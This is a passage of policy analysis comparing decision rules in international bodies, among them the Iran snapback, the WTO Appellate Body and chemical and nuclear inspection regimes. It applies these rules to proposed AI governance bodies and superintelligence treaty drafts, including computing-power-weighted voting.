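A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for talks. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records that the proposal lost by the same margin, 4 votes to 9 with 2 abstentions. Under the reverse rule, even a delay needed nine votes and the consent of Iran's accusers, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

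### The refusal to accept the result

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". In their *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025), the representatives of China, Iran and Russia, rejected the snapback on the grounds that the Europeans had stopped carrying out their own commitments and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. In their view, Resolution 2231 had therefore expired that day with all its provisions.

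The resolution's wording favours the Europeans, because it requires only a notification by a state that takes part in the deal and believes there has been a serious breach. It encourages the parties to use the dispute procedure first but does not require this. Unlike the United States in 2020, the three governments had never left the deal. However, in October 2023 they kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift, and there is a respectable legal argument that a state cannot invoke an agreement it has broken itself. The Europeans replied that Iran had broken the deal first, and no court has ruled on the question.

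Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could obstruct the committee that supervises them, because it works by consensus and Resolution 2231 did not change that. In the first half of 2026 they used this rule to block the committee's reports, an update to its sanctions list and the appointment of eight experts to monitor compliance, according to *Iran* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council. The Council also could not agree on a chair for the committee.

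On 17 September 2026 Russia and China also vetoed an extension of the mandate of the expert panel, which by then had no members. Eleven Security Council members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). The British ambassador said the sanctions themselves were still binding (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). By October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

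The drafters of Resolution 2231 could have foreseen this problem. Sievers and Daws note that some sanctions committees have occasionally used "negative consensus", under which a proposal passes unless all members reject it. If the resolution had applied this rule to the experts and the committee's reports, Russia and China could not have blocked them on their own.

The sanctions still have some effect. The European Union restored its own sanctions within days of the UN deadline, and by June 2026 the committee had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, which governments would be unlikely to make if they considered the sanctions void. But Russia and China, whose compliance is among the most important to Iran, responded to each request by repeating that they were not bound.

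There is little sign that the sanctions made Iran more cooperative. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The following month, the agency's head told the Council that Iran was still denying inspectors access to every site except the Bushehr power station (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). But Israel and the United States had attacked Iran again in February, so nobody can separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the war.

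### Reverse consensus in the World Trade Organization

When a panel rules on a trade dispute between members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the members adopt its report unless they all agree to reject it. Rejection would need the agreement of the state that won, so adoption is practically certain. This reverses the rule used before the WTO opened in 1995, when adopting a ruling under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade required consensus and the losing state could block it.

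The same rule applies when a state asks for a panel, and when the winning state asks to retaliate because the loser has not complied. The winner retaliates by suspending trade concessions, for example by raising tariffs, and the members authorise this unless they all object. Retaliation deprives the losing state of some of the trade benefits of membership, and neither that state nor its allies can veto it.

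But if either side appeals, the members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three people to hear a case. WTO members fill those seats by ordinary consensus.

The United States began blocking all new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2017. It argued that the body had exceeded its authority, missed its deadlines and treated its own past rulings as binding precedent. Other governments shared some of these complaints but wanted to keep the body running while they discussed reforms. In December 2019 the terms of two of its members ended, leaving only one. Since then, according to the European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the WTO has no longer guaranteed a binding settlement with a right of appeal.

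A losing state can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, so the appeal never ends. This restores each member's veto over its own punishment, which the reverse rule had removed. The United States also used this veto in February 2026, when it appealed against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits while continuing to block appointments to the body, as Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reports. On 23 June it blocked, for the 98th time, a proposal from 130 members to fill the seats, according to Kanth (2026), in *Trade*. The US trade representative's office (USTR) says the United States is blocking appointments because members have not addressed its "fundamental concerns" (*U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026).

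As a partial remedy, the European Union, China and other members set up an alternative appeals procedure in 2020 that uses arbitrators. It binds only the members that join, and the United States has not joined.

### Two rules for inspections

Drafters can also use a reverse rule to establish whether a violation has occurred. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of a site in another party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by finding the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, an inspection needs the approval of the treaty's council.

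| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | The inspection proceeds | No inspection |
| Votes needed to change it | 31 of 41 members, to stop the inspection | 30 of 51 members, to approve it |
| Time for the decision | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Fewest members that can prevent an inspection | 31, by voting against it | 22, by voting no or abstaining |

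Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused state may vote, so if both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection. In July 2020, only Russia, China and Iran voted against the Council's demands on Syria. They would have needed 28 more votes to stop a challenge inspection.

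The test ban treaty's threshold for approving an inspection was a compromise, as China had pressed for a higher bar than a simple majority of 26. Once an inspection has begun, the inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days of its approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end it. Ending an inspection therefore takes 26 votes, although 22 members could have prevented it.

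Neither procedure has been used. No party has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. The test ban treaty has not entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

### Unpaid dues and the Board of Peace

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly, without a decision by the other members, when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can still let it vote if circumstances beyond the member's control prevented it from paying.

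Article 19 of the UN Charter gives smaller states a reason to pay their dues. Iran, which blamed American sanctions for its arrears, lost its vote in the General Assembly in January 2022. South Korea paid about $18 million to the UN from Iranian funds frozen in its banks, and Iran regained its vote within weeks. But the rule covers only the Assembly, so a permanent member in arrears would keep its veto in the Security Council.

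Donald Trump launched the Board of Peace in January 2026 and is its first chairman. Its charter lets the chairman remove a member state unless two thirds of the member states veto the decision. The Council of Europe, by contrast, requires a two-thirds vote to expel a member. If the board had 24 members, 16 would have to object to block a removal, so it would stand if nine did not.

Those nine governments would not have to defend the removal in public, while any government that objected would be openly defying the chairman. He also decides whether to renew each member's three-year term, although the term limit does not apply to a state that contributes more than $1 billion in the first year. He can therefore let most memberships lapse without a vote by the other members.

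### The limits of reverse rules

A reverse rule has no effect until a member invokes it. Iran began to exceed the limits of the nuclear deal in 2019, but the Europeans hoped to rescue the deal and did not complain until seven weeks before their right to do so expired. A state that requests a challenge inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. When the United Kingdom blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the OPCW to help identify the substance but did not request an inspection in Russia.

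These risks also discourage false accusations, which a reverse rule would otherwise make easier. Normally an accuser must persuade enough members to pass a measure. Under Resolution 2231, an accuser with a veto didn't need to persuade anyone. It only had to state that it believed Iran was in breach and then vote against continued relief.

Treaties can penalize members that make abusive accusations. The OPCW's Executive Council can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs of an abusive inspection request, and the test ban treaty would let its council suspend the accuser's right to request inspections. The WTO has a better safeguard, because its members adopt a report only after an independent panel has heard both sides. The Board of Peace has neither kind of safeguard, and its chairman does not have to allege any violation.

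Even a justified penalty may fail if a powerful state refuses to accept it. The Soviet Union refused to pay for UN peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East, and by late 1964 it owed enough to lose its vote in the General Assembly under Article 19 of the UN Charter. The United States demanded that the Assembly apply the article, and the Soviet Union threatened to leave the UN. To avoid a confrontation, members went almost the whole session without voting and decided what they could by consensus. In August 1965 the United States gave up its demand. Its representative, Arthur Goldberg, said that if other members could refuse to pay for activities they opposed, his country reserved the right to do the same.

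## Decision rules in existing and proposed AI bodies

The international bodies that governments have created for AI deal with human rights and technology sharing. Rules for punishing a state that builds a forbidden AI system exist only in proposals. The two most detailed proposals borrow from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but they reverse or leave out some of the provisions that made it hard to block action under those treaties.

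### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

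The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It did not yet have enough ratifications in June 2025, the date of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which are part of a plan for the EU to ratify.

Under the convention, a Conference of the Parties discusses problems, recommends interpretations and helps parties settle disputes amicably. It cannot suspend or expel a party for breaking the convention. It can restrict the role in its meetings of a party that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe for a serious violation of the Council's principles, as Russia did in 2022. Parties that never belonged to the Council, such as the United States, can face a similar restriction if the Committee of Ministers cuts off relations with them.

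The convention's only penalty is therefore not tied to how a party uses AI. A government that used AI to persecute its critics would keep its place in the Conference unless the Council of Europe first expelled it. The convention also sets no voting threshold for imposing the restriction. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so any party could then insist on requiring consensus for restrictions too.

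China took no part in the negotiations and can join only by invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. If China joined, the parties would have no way to expel it under the convention.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026). The United States is not among the signatories that these reports name.

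China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026), the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so and the organisation had 38 founding members. The news agency Tatar-inform reports that the Russian government has also accepted the agreement.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article mentions no rules on voting, suspension or withdrawal. It cites a commitment to "extensive consultation", which might mean deciding by consensus, but many bodies that seek consensus can vote if they fail to reach it. The chemical weapons organisation (OPCW), for example, suspended Syria's rights by a vote after failing to reach consensus.

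If the agreement has no clause on excluding members, the other parties would have to rely on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires them all to agree. If it has no clause on leaving, Article 56 allows a party to withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give twelve months' notice.

The Chinese foreign ministry says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation and on building AI capacity in developing countries. An excluded member would then mainly lose services, which would hurt a poor member much more than China. As the host, China might also be able to refuse entry to delegates, as Poland did to Russia's foreign minister in 2022, unless its agreement with the organisation prevents this.

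### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. They had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

A dialogue between two governments has no membership that one side could suspend. Either government can end it by not attending, and it produces no result unless both agree. One of the two draft treaties on superintelligence would set much the same rule for a permanent organisation.

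### Two drafts of a superintelligence treaty

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like present methods. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a second draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It shares much of its wording with the book's treaty, but the United States and China would run the agreement. Both groups of drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer their text as an illustration.

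The Scher agreement would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in declared and monitored facilities. The book's treaty sets the same limit on unmonitored chips. Under both drafts, only parties could own AI hardware that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised it, so membership would carry a valuable right.

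| | The book's treaty | The Scher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Ordering a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Appointing or recalling the head of the technical staff | Two thirds | Consensus |
| Changing technical limits | Majority of the council | The technical body proposes, and each council member has a veto |
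| Using force against a violator | Any party, without a vote | Any party, without a vote |
| Amending the treaty | All parties, each with a veto | Consensus of the council |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and removal or disabling of large chip clusters | The same |
| Power to expel, in the article on the council | None listed | None listed |

### How the two councils decide

The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council modelled on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Article III, the permanent members of the UN Security Council always have a seat on the agency's council but no veto, and each council member has one vote. If the council cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting.

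Ten of the Executive Council's 15 members form a quorum. Article III requires only "a majority", so if ten members attend and all vote, six votes are enough, and fewer if some abstain. An inspection may need more votes, because Article X refers to a majority of the Executive Council, which most naturally means eight of all 15 members. On that reading, a member that abstains or stays away helps the accused state. The difference between the two totals would decide a close vote, though the drafters may not have intended it.

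All parties to the book's treaty also meet in a Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference elects the council's ten non-permanent members and considers compliance cases that the council reports to it. Article III sets a quorum for the Conference but no voting threshold for its decisions, which is a serious gap if the Conference is to judge a violator.

Under the Scher agreement, the United States and China must both agree to any "proactive" decision by the council; otherwise, nothing changes. They can invite other parties to join a debate and see secret information, but those parties cannot vote. Council members pay the whole regular budget. Scher and colleagues write that the council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors". They must mean the IAEA's Board, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no such board. The council only slightly resembles the IAEA's Board, which has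 35 members and no vetoes.

Their better argument for this design is that no agreement can work without the two countries that lead in AI, and that neither will join one it cannot control. A small council can also change the rules quickly as the technology develops. The council can add members, but each new member would also have a veto, so decisions would become harder to reach as the council became more representative.

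Choosing the Director-General, who leads the technical body, would also require consensus. Either country could leave the post vacant, as the United States has done with the seats on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and the draft names no acting head. A vacancy would matter because, in both drafts, the Director-General can change certain limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. These emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. A majority of the council could keep a change in force under the book's draft, but a single member could end it under the Scher agreement by refusing approval.

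Neither draft's Article III stops an accused state on the council from voting on its own case. The state would have one of 15 votes on the book's council, but a veto on the Scher council.

The Scher agreement also uses vetoes to restrain its two leading members. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and cannot start if either refuses. This veto works against the state that wants to train a model, because training is not allowed by default. When the council votes on inspecting a suspected site, the default is no inspection, so a veto protects the suspect.

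### Ordering an inspection

Under both drafts, any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Once the council approves, the state concerned has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Each state can face up to 20 challenge inspections a year, a limit the council can change.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention lets an inspection go ahead unless the council blocks it, whereas both AI drafts require the council's approval. Under the Scher agreement, an accused state that sits on neither council could avoid inspection with the help of either the United States or China. Under the book's treaty, it would need eight of the 15 members to vote against the inspection, abstain or stay away, assuming that approval requires a majority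 of all 15.

One reason to require approval first is that data centres contain military and commercial secrets, and a rival could request inspections to see them. The drafts already limit this danger by capping the number of inspections and restricting what inspectors may pass on. A rule that let the council stop an abusive request would protect secrets without requiring the accused state's allies to approve a justified one.

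In both drafts, the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must each approve the inspectors. The technical staff keep lists of approved people, which should prevent delays if governments clear the names in advance. But neither draft's Article X has a rule for when a state rejects every name. The IAEA has had trouble with a similar right. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed.

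The veto over challenge inspections does less damage where a state has declared its chips, because the Scher agreement provides for continuous monitoring of the facilities that hold them, initially with inspectors on site. The council does not have to approve each visit. The United States and China also receive everything the technical body learns, and may use satellites and other intelligence to check compliance themselves. Challenge inspections matter most at undeclared sites, where intelligence can raise a suspicion but may not be able to confirm it.

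### Disputes and penalties

Under Article XI of the Scher agreement, a party that suspects another of a violation notifies the suspected state, the Director-General and the council. The suspected state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the accuser can ask the council to help settle the matter, and the council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed meetings.

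Scher and colleagues hope that this is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they use force. A state that took every step could still wait six days for inspectors to enter a site, plus the time the council took to decide. It could save most of that time by requesting an inspection at once.

If the council finds a violation, it can:

- require more monitoring or tighter restrictions on the state's AI activities;
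- require the state to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that parties take "protective actions", which can include military force.

A finding of violation presumably counts as a proactive decision itself and therefore needs consensus, so a single member of the Scher council could block it. In the IAEA, by contrast, a majority of the Board can find a state in violation even if powerful members object, as it did with Syria in 2011.

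The book's treaty borrows from the same model. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the commentary on the corresponding article, says the treaty's council could also send its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The permanent members would have no veto in the new agency, but they would have one if the case went to the Security Council.

The list of penalties in the Scher agreement does not include suspension of voting or other rights. Scher and colleagues cite Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for the list, but they do not explain why they leave out this penalty, which the same article allows and the OPCW used against Syria.

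Leaving out expulsion is easier to defend than leaving out suspension, because an expelled state would no longer have to admit inspectors. Making a violator give up its chips would take away the main benefit of membership while leaving its obligations in place. But the other parties can remove the chips only if the violator cooperates or they use force, whereas they can suspend its vote without its help. A suspension clause would therefore have given them a mild penalty they could be sure of carrying out.

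The parties could try to expel a violator under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, but any party except the violator could block the expulsion. Under the Scher agreement, the United States and China could instead add an expulsion clause by amendment, but only if both agreed.

### Force without a collective vote

Under Article XII of both the book's treaty and the Scher agreement, any party can take protective actions, without a council's prior approval, against a state that is developing superintelligence or is about to do so. The target can be a party or a non-party. The actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on the facilities concerned.

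Both drafts require the acting state to have "credible evidence" and its measures to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

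Article XII works much like a reverse decision rule because the council reviews the action only afterwards. One state acts, and the others have to agree before they can condemn it. On the book's council, a majority could find the action unjustified, and the council would report its review to the Conference. On the Scher council, that finding would need consensus, so the United States or China could block any criticism of its own attack or an ally's.

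Scher and colleagues argue that states threatened with extinction would act regardless of a treaty's terms, a point Henry Wallace made about atomic weapons during the Baruch Plan debate. They think an explicit clause would deter violations better and let the treaty limit the use of force. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment that the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, and the June 2025 bombing of Iranian nuclear sites.

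But the state that wants to attack also judges whether its own evidence is credible. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over chemical and biological weapons that Iraq no longer had. A mistake would be at least as easy with AI, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Inspectors could tell the difference, but the Scher council might have failed to agree to send them.

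The legal basis for protective actions is also weak. Both drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Some lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but training a dangerous model is far from being an imminent attack. Under Article 103, the Charter also prevails over any other treaty, so the parties cannot agree their own exception to its ban on force. A government that had just bombed another's data centres probably could not rely much on the parties' promise not to retaliate.

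Inspectors in Iran lost access to almost every site after the bombing, which suggests another drawback of protective actions. A protective action might destroy the chips that other states know about but end the inspections that could have found the rest.

### Changing the treaty and leaving it

*Article XIV* of the book's treaty gives every party a veto over amendments. A third of the parties must support considering a proposal, and every party must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes without a vote unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so indifferent governments cannot hold it up by doing nothing.

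Changes to the voting rules count as amendments. If the treaty began without a power to expel members or a rule barring accused states from voting, one party could therefore block the others from adding either. The parties would need to settle these questions before signing, when the states most likely to object could still refuse to join.

Under the Scher agreement, amendments need only the consensus of the council. Other parties can suggest changes, but the council does not have to adopt them. The commentary refers to a need for substantial support among the parties, but the article does not require any. The United States and China could therefore change all other members' obligations without their consent. Treaty amendments normally bind only the states that accept them, although a treaty may provide otherwise.

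Daßler and colleagues found that states in such a weak position usually want to be able to leave, but both superintelligence drafts place heavy burdens on states that do. Under *Article XV* of the book's treaty, a state may withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During those 12 months, it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It remains exposed to protective actions after it leaves. The Scher agreement has nearly identical terms, except that the council would approve where the hardware went.

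These terms are severe because a state that could leave with its chips might use the treaty to gain time and then start building superintelligence. But if a departing state refused to surrender its hardware, the other parties could only resort to force and sanctions, which, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

The combination is hardest on smaller countries under the Scher agreement, which would have no vote on the council, no veto over amendments and no easy way to withdraw. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, yet both drafts suggest that it should follow the rules without becoming a party, as it does with the NPT, which would give it even less say than members without a council seat.

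Scher and colleagues mention technical ways to make withdrawal harder but leave them out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips. They could place important equipment in other countries, which could seize it if its owner left the agreement. New chips could also have locks that would stop them working without regular approval from several states.

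The locks would build a reverse decision rule into hardware. If the approving states disagreed, the chips would stop working without anyone having to send soldiers or pass a resolution. But each of those states could threaten to withhold its approval over an unrelated dispute, so a government might refuse to let its economy depend on such chips.

### MAGIC, safety institutes and certification

Other proposals focus more on what an AI body should control than on how its members should punish one another. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose giving one international laboratory the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. The proposal expressly leaves aside the rules needed to enforce the ban.

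This omission matters because a state excluded from MAGIC would lose its share of the laboratory's results, a heavier penalty than losing a vote. But it would also have a strong reason to build its own laboratory, and members would need a way to decide how to stop it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pass audits of the model, its security and its developer's management. A network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

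The summary of their proposal does not specify how the network would vote on a pause. If every institute had to agree, any one of them could block a pause to protect companies in its own country. If a majority were enough, foreign officials could halt a project that its home government considered vital. Leaving the decision to technical experts would not remove this conflict, because governments appoint and pay them.

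In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed trade restrictions as a penalty. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose AI regulation met a common standard. States would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Each country would start uncertified, so disagreement that blocked its first certificate would keep it uncertified.

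After that, if a country had to renew its certificate regularly, its opponents could end its access by withholding approval. If the certificate lasted until the organisation revoked it, the country's allies could preserve its access by blocking revocation. The measures would also cost the country's trading partners money, which was an obstacle when Ukraine tried to get the Financial Action Task Force to blacklist Russia.

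### Weighted voting on the Intelsat model

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest the satellite consortium Intelsat as a precedent for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks. Intelsat weighted its members' votes, so an AI body that copied it could give more votes to states that contributed more money or computing power. It would also have to choose which of Intelsat's voting rules to copy.

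The interim agreements gave the United States a veto, but the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, was less favourable to the largest member. No member of its Board of Governors could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the voting shares, or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares.

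Suppose an AI body with 20 governors adopted the later rule, and one state held 40 per cent of the votes. The others would have only 60 per cent, so they could not reach two thirds without it. But 17 governors could still outvote it by the second route. The large state could block a decision only if at least three others voted with it or abstained.

Intelsat's Assembly of Parties could decide, by two thirds of those present and voting, that a state which had broken the agreement had ceased to be a member. Each state had one vote in the Assembly, so Intelsat's weighted voting did not apply to expulsion. An AI body that copied only the weighted voting would leave out the rule under which its largest contributor could be expelled.

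## How each rule would work if the United States or China were accused

Suppose the United States and China both belong to a treaty that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors at a data centre in one of the two countries find a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so at half that speed the run takes about 23 days. The inspectors report it on day ten, and other members want the council to penalise the accused state and order it to stop the run.

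The table applies six decision rules to this invented case. Except under the two-state rule, the council has 15 members, including both powers.

| Rule | Who can block a penalty on the United States | Who can block a penalty on China | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named veto, as in the UN Security Council | The United States, or any other permanent member | China, or any other permanent member | No penalty |
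| Consensus of the United States and China | Either of them | Either of them | No penalty |
| Unanimity without the accused state | Any one of the other 14 members | Any one of the other 14 members | No penalty |
| Simple majority of all 15 members | The United States and seven others | China and seven others | No penalty |
| Two thirds of votes weighted by computing power, without the accused state | China alone, or others with more than a third of the remaining votes | The United States alone | No penalty |
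| Reverse decision rule: ten of 15 must vote to stop the penalty | Any ten members | Any ten members | The penalty takes effect |

When named states hold vetoes, barring the accused state from voting does little, because China could ask Russia to veto the decision, and the United States could ask Britain or France. On a two-state council, barring the accused would leave its main rival as the only judge. Neither power is likely to accept that, so a two-state council cannot deal fairly with a case against one of its own members unless it admits other states.

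Unanimity without the accused state requires 14 votes, and either power could probably find one member willing to withhold its vote. A simple majority is harder to block, because seven other members must refuse their support. This is true whether or not the accused state votes, since eight votes are needed for a majority of either 14 or 15. Either power could plausibly find seven such members. In the UN vote that suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council in 2022, 47 per cent of the members that took part voted against or abstained, and the United States and China both have far more economic influence than Russia.

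The reverse decision rule favours the accuser, who needs only five other members to keep the penalty in place. It would be unworkable on a two-state council, because either power could stop the other's lawful projects by accusing it, and the other would presumably make its own accusation immediately.

### Votes weighted by computing power

An AI body could weight votes by computing power, much as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights them by quota. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up, 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had gone to the United States by October 2026 and about 10 per cent to China, leaving about 18 per cent for everyone else.

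If every member voted and decisions needed two thirds of all votes, the United States could pass or block anything alone, and China could block nothing. If the accused state cannot vote and its votes drop out of the total, the shares change as follows:

- In a case against the United States, 28 points remain and a penalty needs 18.7. The other members have only 18, so they need China. China holds 10/28, or 36 per cent, just enough to block.
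- In a case against China, 90 points remain and a penalty needs 60. The United States holds 72/90, or 80 per cent, and decides alone.

China would rarely want to protect the United States, but it could offer to drop the American case in return for leniency when China is accused. American allies are more likely protectors. They would need more than 9.3 of the 18 points that belong to neither power, and Europe, Japan and other partners may well have that many between them.

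Whether China could block a penalty by itself depends on how its share is rounded. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts that share at less than 10 per cent. At 9 per cent, China would have 32 per cent of the remaining votes, too few to block a penalty alone.

Other estimates of China's share are higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share, about 11 per cent measured by electrical power, will rise to 15 per cent by 2031. It assumes that Europe will then have 5 per cent and the rest of the world, excluding the United States, 11 per cent.

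| Estimate | United States | China | Others | China's share of votes in an American case | American share of votes in a Chinese case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power supplied since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 80% |
| The same, with China at 9% | 72% | 9% | 19% | 32% | 79% |
| Large clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 60% | 88% |
| Europe 2031's assumption for 2031 | 69% | 15% | 16% | 48% | 81% |

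On every estimate, the United States would decide a case against China by itself. A larger American share of the votes makes it easier for China to block a case against the United States, because fewer votes remain once the United States is barred from voting. Banyan Hill reports that 78 per cent of new computing power went to the United States in the first half of 2026. If the American share of all votes reached that level, China could block a case with 7.4 per cent.

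The two countries would also argue about what to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Five American companies owned 71 per cent. If votes were proportional to ownership, China could block an American case only if American owners held about 85 per cent.

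Nobody knows how much computing power China has, either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of other chips as a number of H100s, but calls the answer "unknowable for any tight ranges". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the figure at 4.6 million, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Both estimates include foreign computers that Chinese customers use remotely, and part of the gap may be due to timing. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because the country's infrastructure is opaque.

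Any weights would also soon be out of date, since the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. And the weights would reward members for acquiring the hardware the treaty is meant to control. The body could at least stop the United States from deciding alone by also requiring a majority of members to agree, as the IMF does for expulsion.

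### Vetoes over penalties and vetoes over permissions

The Scher agreement lets the United States and China veto both penalties and permissions. Vetoing a penalty allows a violation to continue, and vetoing a permission stops an activity from starting.

The United States and China can each veto permissions, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve mid-sized training runs. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either can refuse or demand changes without alleging a violation. The smallest run that needs approval takes about a week on 16 H100s, so the rule covers quite small projects. The drafters' commentary describes the rule as "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the article. The drafters would have to settle whether approval is required, because that determines whether a state that gets no answer may go ahead.

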